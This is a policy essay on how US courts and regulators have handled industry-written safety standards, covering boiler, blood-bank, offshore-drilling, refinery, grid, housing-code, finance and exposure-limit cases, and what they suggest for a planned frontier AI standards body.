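American judges can make the people behind a private standard pay for the harm it causes, though they can't rewrite the standard itself. A competitor that a standard shuts out of the market can sue under antitrust law, and someone injured because a standard was too weak can sue for negligence. A body that wrote a safety standard for AI could face both kinds of lawsuit over the same standard.

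### A rigged answer and a packed vote

McDonnell & Miller had long dominated the American market for a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. In 1971 a newer firm, Hydrolevel, won one of McDonnell & Miller's big customers with a version that had a time delay. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a boiler code, which 46 states had adopted. John James, a McDonnell & Miller vice president, was also vice chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman drafted a letter asking ASME whether a time delay met the code. ASME's staff passed the letter to the chairman, who answered it even though he had helped draft it. His reply implied that such devices were unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's product.

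In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court held ASME liable for a letter that its volunteers had arranged to discredit a competitor's product, even if ASME had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. Customers believed the letter because of ASME's reputation, and ASME had let one man speak for it "without any meaningful safeguards". Three justices dissented, pointing out that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about its boiler code and that a single fraudulent reply had exposed the nonprofit to triple damages. That result is harsh, but having a second person check any reply that could hurt a competitor would take little work. A frontier AI standard with vague terms would also produce many questions, and whoever answered them would have nearly as much power as the people who wrote the standard.

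*Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) was a dispute over the text of the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments enact almost unchanged. Allied Tube was the country's largest producer of steel conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through walls. A maker of plastic conduit had asked the National Fire Protection Association to approve its product in the code. An expert panel agreed, so the proposal needed only a simple majority at the association's 1980 annual meeting.

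Steel interests recruited 230 people, including the wife of one of Allied Tube's sales directors, to join the association and vote no. Group leaders directed them with walkie-talkies and hand signals. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. A jury found that Allied Tube had broken none of the association's rules and had acted partly because it genuinely believed plastic conduit was unsafe. The jury still awarded $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples to $11.4 million.

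Companies that lobby a government for a law that hurts their competitors are normally immune from antitrust suits. Allied Tube claimed this immunity, arguing that governments adopted the Code so routinely that influencing it was the best way to influence the law. The Supreme Court agreed that the company had genuinely wanted to influence legislation but rejected the claim, seven to two, because no government had given the association official authority and many of the people voting stood to gain from keeping a competitor out. The Court reasoned that if aiming to influence the law were enough for immunity, competitors could agree on a price and escape liability by proposing it to a regulator. The steel makers could still lobby legislators directly or present scientific evidence to the association.

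The damages covered only the harm the Code did by itself in the market, not harm from governments enacting it. The Sixth Circuit later granted immunity in a case where government adoption had caused the harm, according to A&O Shearman's *Sixth Circuit Applies Noerr-Pennington to Private Standard-Setting Organization*. Companies that write a standard may therefore be safer from antitrust suits if a law makes it compulsory than if a law merely mentions it. An AI developer excluded by a compulsory standard might have to challenge the law instead.

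### What Congress protected in 2004

The *Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004* requires courts to judge standards bodies' work on standards under the "rule of reason", which weighs harm to competition against benefits, rather than treat it as automatically illegal. A body that notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) of its work owes only actual damages rather than triple damages. According to the law firm Venable (2004), the rule of reason applies even without that notice.

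The companies on the committee get no such protection. In a case like *Allied Tube*, an association that had given notice would owe at most $3.8 million, but the steel company would still owe $11.4 million. The Act also excludes price agreements, the division of markets and any exchange of commercial information that the standard doesn't reasonably require.

Only bodies that meet the federal requirements for voluntary consensus standards qualify. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would struggle to meet the balance requirement if its three founders controlled it. Even if it qualified, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would remain exposed to liability.

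### Agreements on safety and on pace

Rival developers could defend a shared test for dangerous biological knowledge fairly easily, since it gives customers useful information and leaves the companies free to compete. A shared pause is riskier because it restricts what they produce. Lawfare calls coordinated pausing a hard antitrust case. Courts treat price fixing and market division as automatically illegal but apply the rule of reason to most other agreements, and a safety pause has features of both kinds of agreement.

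A lawsuit now raises this issue. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging developers to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued the companies in a federal court in California (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that a coordinated slowdown makes their subscriptions worth less. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to companies asking Congress for regulation. *Allied Tube* supports that distinction. The hard part for the plaintiffs will be proving an agreement, because publicly praising a rival's proposal doesn't commit a company to anything.

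Antitrust officials have offered developers little reassurance. In April 2026 Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he wanted America to be an AI giant but didn't want companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration" (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). The Justice Department and the FTC had withdrawn their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which described "safety zones" for such work, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes. In February they began considering new guidance, and they took comments until 21 May (Justice Department, *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment*, 2026). AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The administration called this "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360,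 *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

It is hard to tell how much safety work the uncertainty prevents. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, points to a 2025 joint evaluation in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested only models they had already released. Antitrust law may explain that limit, but the companies also had good commercial reasons not to show each other unreleased models.

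### When a whole industry is careless

In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio forecasts would have warned the captains to take shelter, as four other tows did, but the radios on board didn't work. The radios belonged to the captains, because only one towing company supplied its tugs with them.

In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit held a tug owner liable for not equipping its tugs with reliable radios, even though most of the industry didn't either. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be slow to adopt new devices, and that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". A reliable radio cost little, and a tug pulling half a mile of heavy barges had no other way to learn of a coming storm.

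Hand went further than the case required, since the industry had no settled custom and at least one company supplied radios. But a plaintiff suing an AI developer would often be in the same position, able to point to one competitor that took the precaution the developer omitted. In penalty cases such as *B & B Insulation*, the need for fair notice encourages courts to judge an employer by its industry's own custom, so custom normally protected the employer. Hand's ruling avoids this circularity by letting a jury in a negligence suit decide that the whole industry should have done more.

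### The association that set the blood standard

William Snyder had heart surgery in New Jersey in August 1984 and received platelets infected with HIV. No direct test for the virus was available until the following March. Almost every American blood bank belonged to the American Association of Blood Banks (AABB), which wrote standards for its members and inspected the banks every year. The director of the bank that supplied Snyder's platelets called those standards "basically the Bible of the blood center". New Jersey's health department required blood banks to follow the AABB's standards on donors' medical histories and accepted the AABB's inspections in place of the state's own.

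In January 1983 federal disease investigators had urged blood banks to question donors directly about whether they belonged to high-risk groups, take detailed medical histories, and use surrogate tests, which detect something that usually accompanies a disease. The most promising was a test for an antibody to hepatitis B. In a federal study, 88% of the gay men with AIDS and all the drug users with AIDS tested positive, compared with an estimated 5% of healthy men outside the high-risk groups.

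The AABB recommended medical histories but opposed direct questioning and laboratory screening. It said that the evidence was inconclusive and that the measures would cost too much and waste too much blood. Yet the chairman of its committee on the subject had written privately in December 1982 that his "best guess" was an infectious agent that blood could spread. A month later he advised that the most the association could do was "buy time". Several blood banks began surrogate testing on their own in 1983 and 1984.

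Suing only the blood bank would have been difficult because most courts at the time judged blood suppliers by the practice of their profession, which the AABB had largely defined. By the end of the trial, the AABB was the only defendant left. The jury found it negligent for not recommending surrogate testing and 30% responsible for damages of $1.35 million, so it owed $405,000.

New Jersey's highest court upheld the verdict six to one in *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996). The court reasoned that the AABB had sought responsibility for the safety of blood and that hospitals and patients relied on it. The danger had to be foreseeable but did not have to be proven. The AABB argued that its large role in public policy should protect it from liability. The court replied that no law had created the association and no official supervised it. The association had made its decision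 in closed meetings, and its members had a financial interest in a billion-dollar business. The court therefore treated New Jersey's reliance on the AABB as evidence of the association's power, not as a reason to give it the state's immunity.

Justice Garibaldi, dissenting, noted that no government agency had recommended surrogate testing either, and that officials who made the same mistake would have been immune. She would have held the AABB liable only for bad faith, because juries judge hard policy decisions with hindsight. That is a reasonable concern for any body that has to set standards before the science is settled, but it is weaker in this case because the private memos were written at the time.

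The law firm Reed Smith (2000) describes a California case with the opposite result. The court found that the AABB owed no duty to another infected patient, whose biggest obstacle was showing that the harm had been foreseeable. Several frontier developers are based in California, so that ruling may matter more to an AI standards body than *Snyder* does. New Jersey kept relying on the AABB after *Snyder*, and its later rules incorporated the association's standards "as amended and supplemented", which is a dynamic reference.

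The *Snyder* court distinguished the AABB from the National Association of Securities Dealers, FINRA's predecessor, which Congress had empowered by statute and the SEC supervised. Another court had given the association immunity for disciplining its members. A self-regulatory organisation for AI with a similar statute might get the same protection, but the planned Standards Authority would have no statute to rely on.

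### What following a standard is worth in court

In most negligence cases, a developer may use its compliance with a standard as evidence that it took care, but the jury can still find the developer careless. Product liability law, which asks whether a product was defective, works similarly in most states, though a minority refuse to consider industry standards. Fryc adds that compliance usually helps a company avoid punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation for especially bad conduct. Compliance has not always helped companies that knew of a remaining danger or resisted a safer design to save money. Frontier developers test their own models extensively, so their internal results could be damaging evidence.

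Fryc also writes that courts are already using NIST's risk framework to decide what reasonable care requires of AI companies. That looks like a prediction, because the negligence rulings he cites involve a school district and a cruise line. He cites one AI case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from a federal court in Florida, to show that people are suing chatbot companies over defective products. That doesn't establish how much protection a developer gets from following consensus practice.

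A statute can make compliance a defence, as Texas has done. Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would protect developers from product liability suits if they tested their systems "consistent with industry best practices" and gave the state's attorney general information about training data, foreseeable risks and test results. Whether an injured person could win compensation would then depend partly on the industry's own practices.

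Suppose a developer runs only the industry's usual test for dangerous biological knowledge, and someone then uses its model to cause a $10 billion disaster. An extra test costing $5 million would have halved the chance of such a disaster from 1% to 0.5%. Suppose also that a jury would have a 40% chance of finding the usual practice negligent, but would never blame a developer that ran the extra test. The developer's expected damages before release would be:

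| How the law treats the usual practice | Without the extra test | With the extra test | Saving from the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| As evidence of care | $40 million | $0 | $40 million |
| As no defence, with liability even for careful developers | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| As a complete safe harbour | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Only the safe harbour removes the financial reason to run the test. But liability also gives a weak incentive to prevent very large disasters. If the developer could pay no more than $1 billion before going bankrupt, the savings in the first two rows would fall to $4 million and $5 million, and the test would no longer be clearly worth its cost. Even the richest developer could not pay for the worst disasters these laws address.

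A legislature could keep more of the incentive by denying the safe harbour to a developer that knew the usual test missed something. That exception would apply to conduct like the AABB's, but it would give developers a reason not to look for flaws. To avoid that, the exception would have to cover flaws that a reasonable developer would have found, and a jury would again have to decide what reasonable care required.

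## Case histories from boilers, oil drilling, electricity, housing and finance

Lawsuits cover only the standards that someone had the money and a reason to litigate. An industry's history also shows who wrote its rules, how they became law, and what officials did when the text was weak.

### Boilers

On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and levelled the building. According to ASME's *140 Years and Counting*, broken beams and machinery trapped many survivors, and burning coals started fires fed by leaking gas lines. The explosion killed 58 people and injured 117.

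Massachusetts appointed a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, with seats for the state's chief inspector, boiler makers, boiler users, insurers and operating engineers. Its rules came out in 1908. Other states began writing their own, so a boiler that was legal in one state could be illegal in the next, and manufacturers wanted a single code. ASME, the engineering society, formed a committee in 1911 and published its first code in 1915. ASME lists manufacturers, users and government agencies among those who took part. Most American states and Canadian provinces later wrote the code into law.

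Inspectors check that boilers meet the code. Insurers began inspecting boilers in the 1860s because they had to pay when one exploded. In 1919 state inspectors formed a National Board to make their work uniform. A manufacturer still can't put ASME's mark on a boiler until an authorised inspector, usually employed by an insurance company, has checked it.

A state that thought the code too weak could amend it before adopting it or keep its own rules, and Massachusetts had already shown that a state could write its own rules. The arrangement could still be abused, and a competitor of Hydrolevel used ASME's interpretation of the code against the company.

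By a commonly cited count, 1,300 to 1,400 boilers a year were exploding in the United States around 1910. The National Board recorded 127 deaths from boilers and other pressure vessels in the ten years from 1992 to 2001, about twice as many as in the Brockton explosion alone. *Pressure vessel safety*, an article in the Oak Ridge National Laboratory's review, credits codes and standards for this reliability.

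The code probably deserves some of the credit, but these figures can't show how much. One is a count of explosions and the other a count of deaths, and neither is adjusted for the number of boilers in use. Over the same decades, factories replaced steam engines with electric motors, and boiler makers replaced riveted plates with welded steel. Insurers would presumably have kept inspecting boilers without a national code. A better test would compare explosions per boiler between states that adopted the code early and states that adopted it late.

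### Offshore drilling

The American Petroleum Institute (API) is the oil industry's main lobbying group and also writes many of its safety standards. It had more than 600 standards by 2018, and federal regulations referred to them more than 430 times, according to its testimony to Congress (Rorick, 2018). The Minerals Management Service, the Interior Department agency that regulated offshore drilling until 2010, adopted many API standards as regulations.

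On 20 April 2010 gas and oil burst from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and set fire to the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven people died, and the well leaked more than four million barrels of oil. President Obama appointed the Oil Spill Commission, which reported the following January. Its chapter on the industry, *Changing Business as Usual*, concluded that lobbying by the American Petroleum Institute (API) had "compromised" API's ability to set reliable drilling standards. One industry representative told the Commission that API's proposals increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", a level almost every operator could easily reach, rather than the industry's best practice.

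An anonymous remark is weak evidence by itself, but this one fits the earlier example of five developers, given a body that needs nearly everyone's agreement. The Commission also had firmer evidence in API's record of opposing regulation. API had written a recommended practice for managing safety, RP 75. When the regulator tried to require all offshore companies to have such a system, API led the opposition for years and argued that the practice should stay voluntary. Many of the same companies already worked under similar rules in the North Sea, where Britain had introduced them after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988. The Interior Department announced the requirement in September 2010, five months after the blowout.

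API also opposed changes to incident reporting that would have helped the regulator spot dangers. According to the Oil Spill Commission, the government dropped one such proposal after the White House budget office accepted the industry's complaints about its cost. Companies therefore had no legal duty to report near misses, so the regulator and the committees writing the standards had less information to learn from.

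Because the Interior Department relied on API's texts, the law had the same gaps they did. No meaningful federal rule covered how to cement a deepwater well or test the cement. There was also no rule for the negative-pressure test, in which the crew lowers the pressure inside a well to see whether oil or gas leaks in. At Macondo, Halliburton supplied cement that had repeatedly failed its own laboratory tests, and the crew carried on after the pressure test gave troubling results.

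Better rules might have stopped the work at either point, but a company that ignores its own laboratory's results might also ignore a regulation. The Commission traced the immediate causes to a series of management mistakes by BP, Halliburton and the rig's owner, Transocean.

API's *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements* (2011) objected that the Commission was judging an entire industry by "a single incident". That is a fair objection to any claim about how often such disasters happen, but the Commission also had other figures. It listed 79 accidents between 1996 and 2009 in which companies in the Gulf lost control of a well, and it found that deaths per hour worked from 2004 to 2009 were more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones. The evidence of API's lobbying also didn't depend on the accident.

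The law never required the regulator to accept API's standards. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, have described how offshore agencies send their own experts to the industry's committees and often add requirements to the finished standard. But the Minerals Management Service was short of technical staff, and its budget stayed flat or fell while deepwater production boomed. It also collected the government's income from oil leases, so it was under political pressure to let drilling continue.

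#### What changed after 2010

The government split up the Minerals Management Service and gave responsibility for safety to a new agency, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE). The National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023) lists other improvements, including compulsory safety management, new rules on well control, equipment for capping deepwater wells and updates to more than 250 API standards. The committee thought the industry had become better at managing the risk of a catastrophe. It relied on its own judgement because BSEE's accident data showed no clear trend. Major accidents are too rare to reveal one, and the figures on loss of well control vary too much.

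The Commission had also recommended a private safety body separate from API and other trade associations. API instead set up a Center for Offshore Safety within its own standards and certification arm, according to ISHN's *Petroleum industry to create center for offshore safety*. The centre focused on RP 75 (OGJ's *API board approve industry offshore safety center*). The National Academies' *Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* (2016) repeated the call for a body with no advocacy role and suggested making the existing centre independent. The centre's director replied that it had already put several of the recommended programmes in place and that non-members could use its tools too (OGJ's *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety* (2016)). Both claims may well be true, but they don't address the conflict of interest in having a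 trade association run the safety body.

Harvard EELP's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule* records repeated changes to the government's own rules on well control: the Obama administration tightened them in 2016, the first Trump administration loosened them in 2019, the Biden administration revised them in 2023, and BSEE proposed to relax some of them again in February 2026. One of the latest proposals would give operators 120 days instead of 90 to begin investigating a failed blowout preventer, the device meant to seal a well in an emergency.

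Environmental groups sued over the 2019 version, arguing among other things that the public had no proper chance to comment on an API bulletin the rule incorporated. POGO, a watchdog group, called one late addition to the rule a "surprise gift" to the industry.

The references also went out of date. API published a fourth edition of RP 75 in 2019, but the regulations still cited the third when BSEE (2025) listed an update among its plans. In June 2026, BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026) added 23 standards to the regulations and updated 40 of the 125 already there. BSEE had proposed the change two and a half years earlier. One of the 23 added standards, on gas meters, dated from 2013.

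BSEE expected the standards to cost companies nothing extra "because industry currently uses these standards". If so, the rule will change little about what companies do, though it will stop them from abandoning the standards later. Most of these standards concern measuring oil and gas, where following industry practice is probably harmless. The same reasoning would be circular for a safety standard, because the regulator would be relying on what companies already do to decide what they should do.

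### "Good engineering practices" in refineries and chemical plants

A 1992 federal workplace rule is worded more like the frontier AI laws than any of these regulations is. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued it for plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals. Employers must document that their equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices", and their inspections and tests must follow such practices. Like California's "industry-consensus best practices", the phrase does not name a specific document, but employers must comply with the practices rather than just describe how they use them.

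Companies and OSHA have disagreed about what this requires. The practices may come from consensus codes such as ASME's, from other trade publications or, in some circumstances, from a company's internal standards. OSHA accepts that employers may choose among them, provided the choice suits the equipment. Many of the published documents are "recommended practices" that mix "shall" with "should", and "should" was often intended as advice.

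In a June 2015 memorandum, OSHA told its inspectors to presume a violation if an employer departed from a "shall" in a standard it had adopted, and to look into departures from a "should". A standards committee's choice between the two words could therefore determine whether a refinery was breaking the law. Industry groups went to court, arguing that the memorandum was a new rule issued without public comment. OSHA replaced it with a softer one in May 2016.

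The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005 shows the effect such a clause can have. The blast killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The Oil Spill Commission's chapter quotes the head of the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, telling a Senate subcommittee that the equipment behind it was "1950s-era" and that many companies had eliminated such equipment long before. BP had considered replacing the equipment in 2002 but decided against it, partly to save money.

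In 2009 OSHA proposed $87 million in penalties against BP over its Texas City refinery. The penalties covered hundreds of alleged failures to follow accepted practice, many involving pressure-relief devices. BP later paid about $64 million to settle most of the case.

The clause was much less useful against a danger the industry had not recognised. All 15 people who died were in or near temporary office trailers close to the unit that exploded. API's guidance on siting buildings at the time did not forbid trailers there, so a company could have followed it and still put its workers in the path of the blast. API published stricter guidance only in 2007.

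OSHA's rule also deals only loosely with old equipment. An employer may keep equipment built to a code that is no longer in general use if it documents that the equipment is safe, so a new edition of the code doesn't automatically require anyone to rebuild. In 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency, which has a parallel rule, told companies to look for gaps between the standards they had built to and the current ones. A year later it said it would reconsider that rule.

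A frontier AI law that required developers to *follow* best practices would raise all these problems, and regulators would have far fewer published documents to draw on than OSHA, which can cite a century of engineering codes. The first few disputes would probably be about whether a practice counted as generally accepted.

### Electricity

On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Utilities already had reliability standards, written by an industry council now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), but following them was voluntary. In 2005 Congress made such standards compulsory, with penalties of up to $1 million a day.

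The 2005 law is unusually strict about who writes standards and who approves them. NERC writes the standards, and companies and others with an interest in the grid vote on them in groups, such as plant owners and large customers. A standard needs a weighted two-thirds majority before it goes to NERC's board, whose trustees are independent of the industry. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) then approves the standard or sends it back, giving "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise. FERC can order NERC to write a standard on a particular subject, but it can't write one itself or edit NERC's text.

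FERC recognised NERC as the official standard-writer in July 2006. In March 2007 it approved 83 of the 107 standards NERC had submitted, but asked for improvements to 56 of those approved. The approved standards became binding that June, almost four years after the blackout.

Preparing power plants for cold weather took much longer.

| Date | What happened | Rules on cold weather |
|---|---|---|
| February 2011 | Cold shuts down power plants in Texas and the Southwest | None; federal and NERC staff recommend winter preparations, and NERC publishes voluntary guidance |
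| January 2018 | Cold causes more failures in the south-central states | None; staff recommend a compulsory standard in 2019 |
| February 2021 | A winter storm leaves more than 4.5 million Texans without power, and at least 210 people die | NERC is still working on a standard |
| August 2021 | FERC approves the first requirements | Binding from April 2023 |
| February 2023 | FERC approves a stricter standard but orders changes | NERC replaces it before it takes effect |
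| June 2024 | FERC approves the revised standard and orders more changes | Binding from October 2024 |

Nearly twelve years passed between the 2011 recommendations and the first binding requirement. FERC shares the blame, because it could have ordered NERC to write a standard at any time after 2011 and didn't. An earlier standard would not have prevented all the outages. The federal inquiry into the 2021 storm attributed 44% of the failures at power plants to frozen equipment and 31% to fuel problems, most of which involved natural gas. NERC has no authority over gas wells.

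NERC can also move quickly. In April 2013 attackers shot and disabled 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California. The following March FERC gave NERC 90 days to submit a standard on physical security. NERC met the deadline, and FERC approved the standard in November 2014. The voting rules were the same as for cold weather, so they can't explain the difference in speed. The deadline may explain it, but the task was also easier, since the standard required owners to assess and protect only a limited number of critical sites.

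In August 2024 NERC's members voted down a standard, ordered by FERC, on how solar plants, wind farms and batteries should behave during grid disturbances. The board then used a special power for the first time to take the standard forward anyway. An independent board can do this only if its rules allow it to act without the members' approval. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have no public supervisor to set a deadline like the one for physical security.

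### Housing

The International Code Council, a private association whose members include many building officials, publishes model codes for houses and for energy efficiency every three years. The codes have no legal force until a state or city adopts them, usually in a particular edition and often with changes.

In October 2019 *The New York Times* reported that the Council had an undisclosed agreement with the National Association of Home Builders, the industry's lobbying group. The agreement guaranteed the builders four of the eleven seats on each of two committees that considered changes to the residential codes, including the energy code.

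The builders held only four of the committee's eleven seats, and government officials cast the final vote on each code. But if the four builders voted together against a proposal, it needed six of the other seven votes to win the committee's support. Once the committee had rejected a proposal, the officials could approve it only by a two-thirds majority. The builders therefore had a good chance of raising the required vote from a half to two-thirds, and few people outside the process would have known why.

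The builders had a serious argument. Insulation and better windows raise the price of a house, which can stop a family from buying it even if they would save on heating later. The agreement prevented other people from judging how much weight the committees gave to that argument and how much to the builders' seats.

The Energy Department estimated that the 2015 and 2018 editions of the energy code each cut energy use in new homes by less than 2%. For the 2021 edition, city and state officials voted in unusually large numbers, and the estimated saving rose to about 9%. Builders and gas companies challenged the result. The Council refused to throw out the officials' votes, but it removed a few provisions, including one on wiring for electric cars, because it judged them outside the code's purpose.

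In March 2021 the Council took the final vote on the energy code away from government officials. Committees now write the code under the procedure that most American standards bodies use, and officials have a third of the committee seats. The Council argued that this would bring in more expertise and allow more discussion. Supporters of stricter codes saw it as a response to a vote the industry had lost.

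The Energy Department estimated that the next edition, in 2024, saved about 8% more energy, so the new process has not stopped progress on efficiency. But after further appeals from industry groups, the Council's board moved several disputed provisions into optional appendices, including those on preparing homes for electric appliances and car chargers. A state that wants these provisions now has to add them, whereas previously a state that objected would have had to remove them.

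Replacing a vote by public officials with a formally balanced committee can thus be a step backwards. The federal definition of a voluntary consensus standard wouldn't rule this out, because it only requires the new process to be open and balanced.

States are legally free to amend a weak energy code or write their own, as California does. But builders lobby state legislatures too, and many states have stayed on old editions for years.

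### Finance

FINRA descends from a brokers' association registered under a 1938 law. *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), a lobbyist's opinion article in the Washington Examiner, points out that Congress didn't generally require brokers to join a self-regulatory organisation until 1983. FINRA now oversees about 3,200 firms. The SEC must approve most of its rules and, unlike FERC, can also add to or change them.

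FINRA's best claim to success is that it examines every member firm at least once every four years. Investment advisers have no comparable self-regulatory body, and in 2011 SEC staff reported that the agency's inspections of them had fallen to an average of one every eleven years. The SEC has since inspected advisers more often, and a frequent inspection isn't necessarily a good one, but the comparison supports the view that industry funding can pay for work that Congress underfunds.

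FINRA also runs a free public database of brokers' disciplinary records, which helps customers avoid bad brokers, but it lets many of those brokers stay in business. In a 2019 paper, the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used the database and found that about 7% of financial advisers had a record of misconduct. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of those who did found another in the industry within a year.

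Other evidence is less favorable to FINRA. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has called its fines too low, and according to Kahn, he thinks some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", but according to SLCG Economic Consulting, it applied the label to none in the first year. SLCG thought at least 13 firms deserved it. SLCG works for law firms in securities cases, so it has some interest in finding fault, but it used public records that others can check.

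In 2009 a committee of FINRA's board found that its examiners had missed warnings about the fraud run by Allen Stanford, who sold billions of dollars of worthless certificates of deposit. The SEC had also missed warnings about Stanford, so the case doesn't show that a government agency would have done better.

Public governors outnumber industry governors on FINRA's board, but Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) warn in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the public governors' own interests can shift over time and pull the board away from its public purpose. They call this "composition drift". They also compare AI developers that fund their own evaluators to the companies that, before the 2008 financial crisis, paid the credit-rating agencies that rated their debt. They propose funding the writing of safety specifications entirely from outside the industry and letting developers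 fund shared testing equipment.

FINRA is also an uncertain guide to AI because it has so many members. If its 3,200 firms paid equal fees, it would lose 0.03% of its income when one left, while a body funded equally by six AI developers would lose 17%. The largest brokers actually pay much more than the small ones, but none is as important to FINRA as Google or OpenAI would be to an AI body. FINRA can also learn from thousands of complaints by customers who lost money, whereas an AI body set up to prevent catastrophes would have none to learn from if it succeeded.

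### Features of the good and bad outcomes

| Case | Did the standard-writer or its voters have a stake in weak rules? | Could the government write its own text? | How often did failures test the rules? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boilers | Some of them | Yes, and Massachusetts had | Very often | Explosions became rare |
| Offshore drilling | Yes | Yes, but it lacked staff | Disasters were rare | Serious gaps until 2010, then improvement |
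| Refineries and chemical plants | Often | Yes, after a slow rulemaking | Sometimes | Caught a company that lagged, missed a danger the industry overlooked |
| Electricity | Yes, many of the voters | No, it could only order or return one | Every few winters, for cold | Twelve years for cold weather, eight months for physical security |
| Housing | Yes, four seats in eleven | Yes | No sudden failures | Small gains, then larger ones |
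| Finance | Yes, as a minority of the board | Yes | Often, through complaints | Frequent inspections, doubtful penalties |

The power to replace a weak standard doesn't explain why some cases went well and others badly. The Minerals Management Service had that power and left gaps for years, while FERC lacked it and got a standard on physical security in eight months. A regulator seems to need staff who can recognise a weak standard and a reason to act on what they find. A deadline helped in the electricity case, and the FRONTIER Act at least sets a 180-day deadline for its first regulations.

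Separating standard-writing from lobbying looks more useful. API's roles as standard-writer and lobbyist conflicted openly when it opposed making its own recommended practice compulsory. The homebuilders got their seats through an agreement the public couldn't see. ASME also had manufacturers on its committees, but many of them wanted a code strict enough to satisfy every state so they wouldn't have to build to several different ones. Frontier developers may have a similar reason to support one national standard, though they could save just as much from a weak one.

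Boiler regulation had advantages that would be hard to reproduce for AI. Boilers exploded so often that inspectors could soon see whether a rule was working and insurers could estimate the risk. Insurers who misjudged it could lose money. An insurer has no record to price from when a disaster has never happened, and it could avoid most of the loss by capping its payout. Boiler inspectors could also measure the thickness of a plate, but AI evaluators can't yet measure so directly whether a model will deceive its users.

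In several cases, officials acted only after people had died or millions had lost power. Reports on smaller failures had sometimes already recommended the same measures, as the 2011 inquiry into frozen power plants did. A frontier AI regulator would be more likely to act early if developers had to report near misses, which offshore companies did not have to do before Macondo. The incident reports that California, New York and Illinois require could supply some of that evidence.

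These cases can't tell us how often industry-written standards fail. Historians, journalists and official commissions write about disasters and secret deals, and ASME has an obvious reason to celebrate its boiler code. Suppose that 1,000 laws relied on private standards and 20 of those standards failed badly. Someone who studied four notorious failures and one famous success would see a failure rate of 80%, when the true rate was 2%. The true rate could also be higher than the known failures suggest, because nobody notices a weak standard until something tests it. The gap in the federal rules on deepwater cement already existed in 2009, when the Gulf had gone thirty years without a major spill.

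## Measurements of who writes standards and how fast they age

Case histories are disproportionately about disasters, but researchers can also count across a whole list of standards or a committee's full membership. The results depend heavily on how the researchers classify people and documents, because standards bodies publish little about who wrote what.

### Exposure limits that rested on company evidence

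The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH) publishes limits on workers' exposure to chemicals. Despite its name, it is a voluntary organisation with no formal tie to the government. Its first members were public officials; academics and industry consultants joined within a few years.

Castleman and Ziem (1988), in *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, reviewed ACGIH's published explanations of its limits for just under 600 substances. Where an explanation cited unpublished company reports or messages, they judged how much the limit depended on that material. They considered it important for 89 substances, and it was the only evidence for another 15. Together, these 104 substances make up more than a sixth of the list.

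Castleman and Ziem had no fixed test of importance and expected other experts to produce slightly different lists. Their figure of 15 depends less on judgement. An environmental newsletter, RACHEL's Environment and Health Weekly, later reported that at least 104 limits had no other basis, about seven times as many as Castleman and Ziem found.

The count measures how much the committee depended on companies, and a limit based on company evidence could still be good. Companies also held most of the evidence. No federal agency regulated hazards in ordinary workplaces until 1971, and university researchers relied on industry for money and access. The committee's chairman, Herbert Stokinger, complained that companies sent him too little, and called the chemical industry's data on new substances "pathetic". Limits without company evidence often had weak support too. West German officials, who had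 adopted ACGIH's values in 1955, later reviewed their own list and found that fewer than 10% of the limits had sufficient support from animal tests and field experience.

The committee's minutes show that between 1972 and 1976 employees of Dow and DuPont were mainly responsible for reviewing the evidence on their own companies' major products. Hervey Elkins, a longtime member, objected in his 1975 retirement letter. He believed an industry representative had recommended the committee's limit for ethylene glycol, which volunteers had found intolerable within minutes or even seconds. He added that these representatives often proposed limits far above the exposure levels at which their own plants took action.

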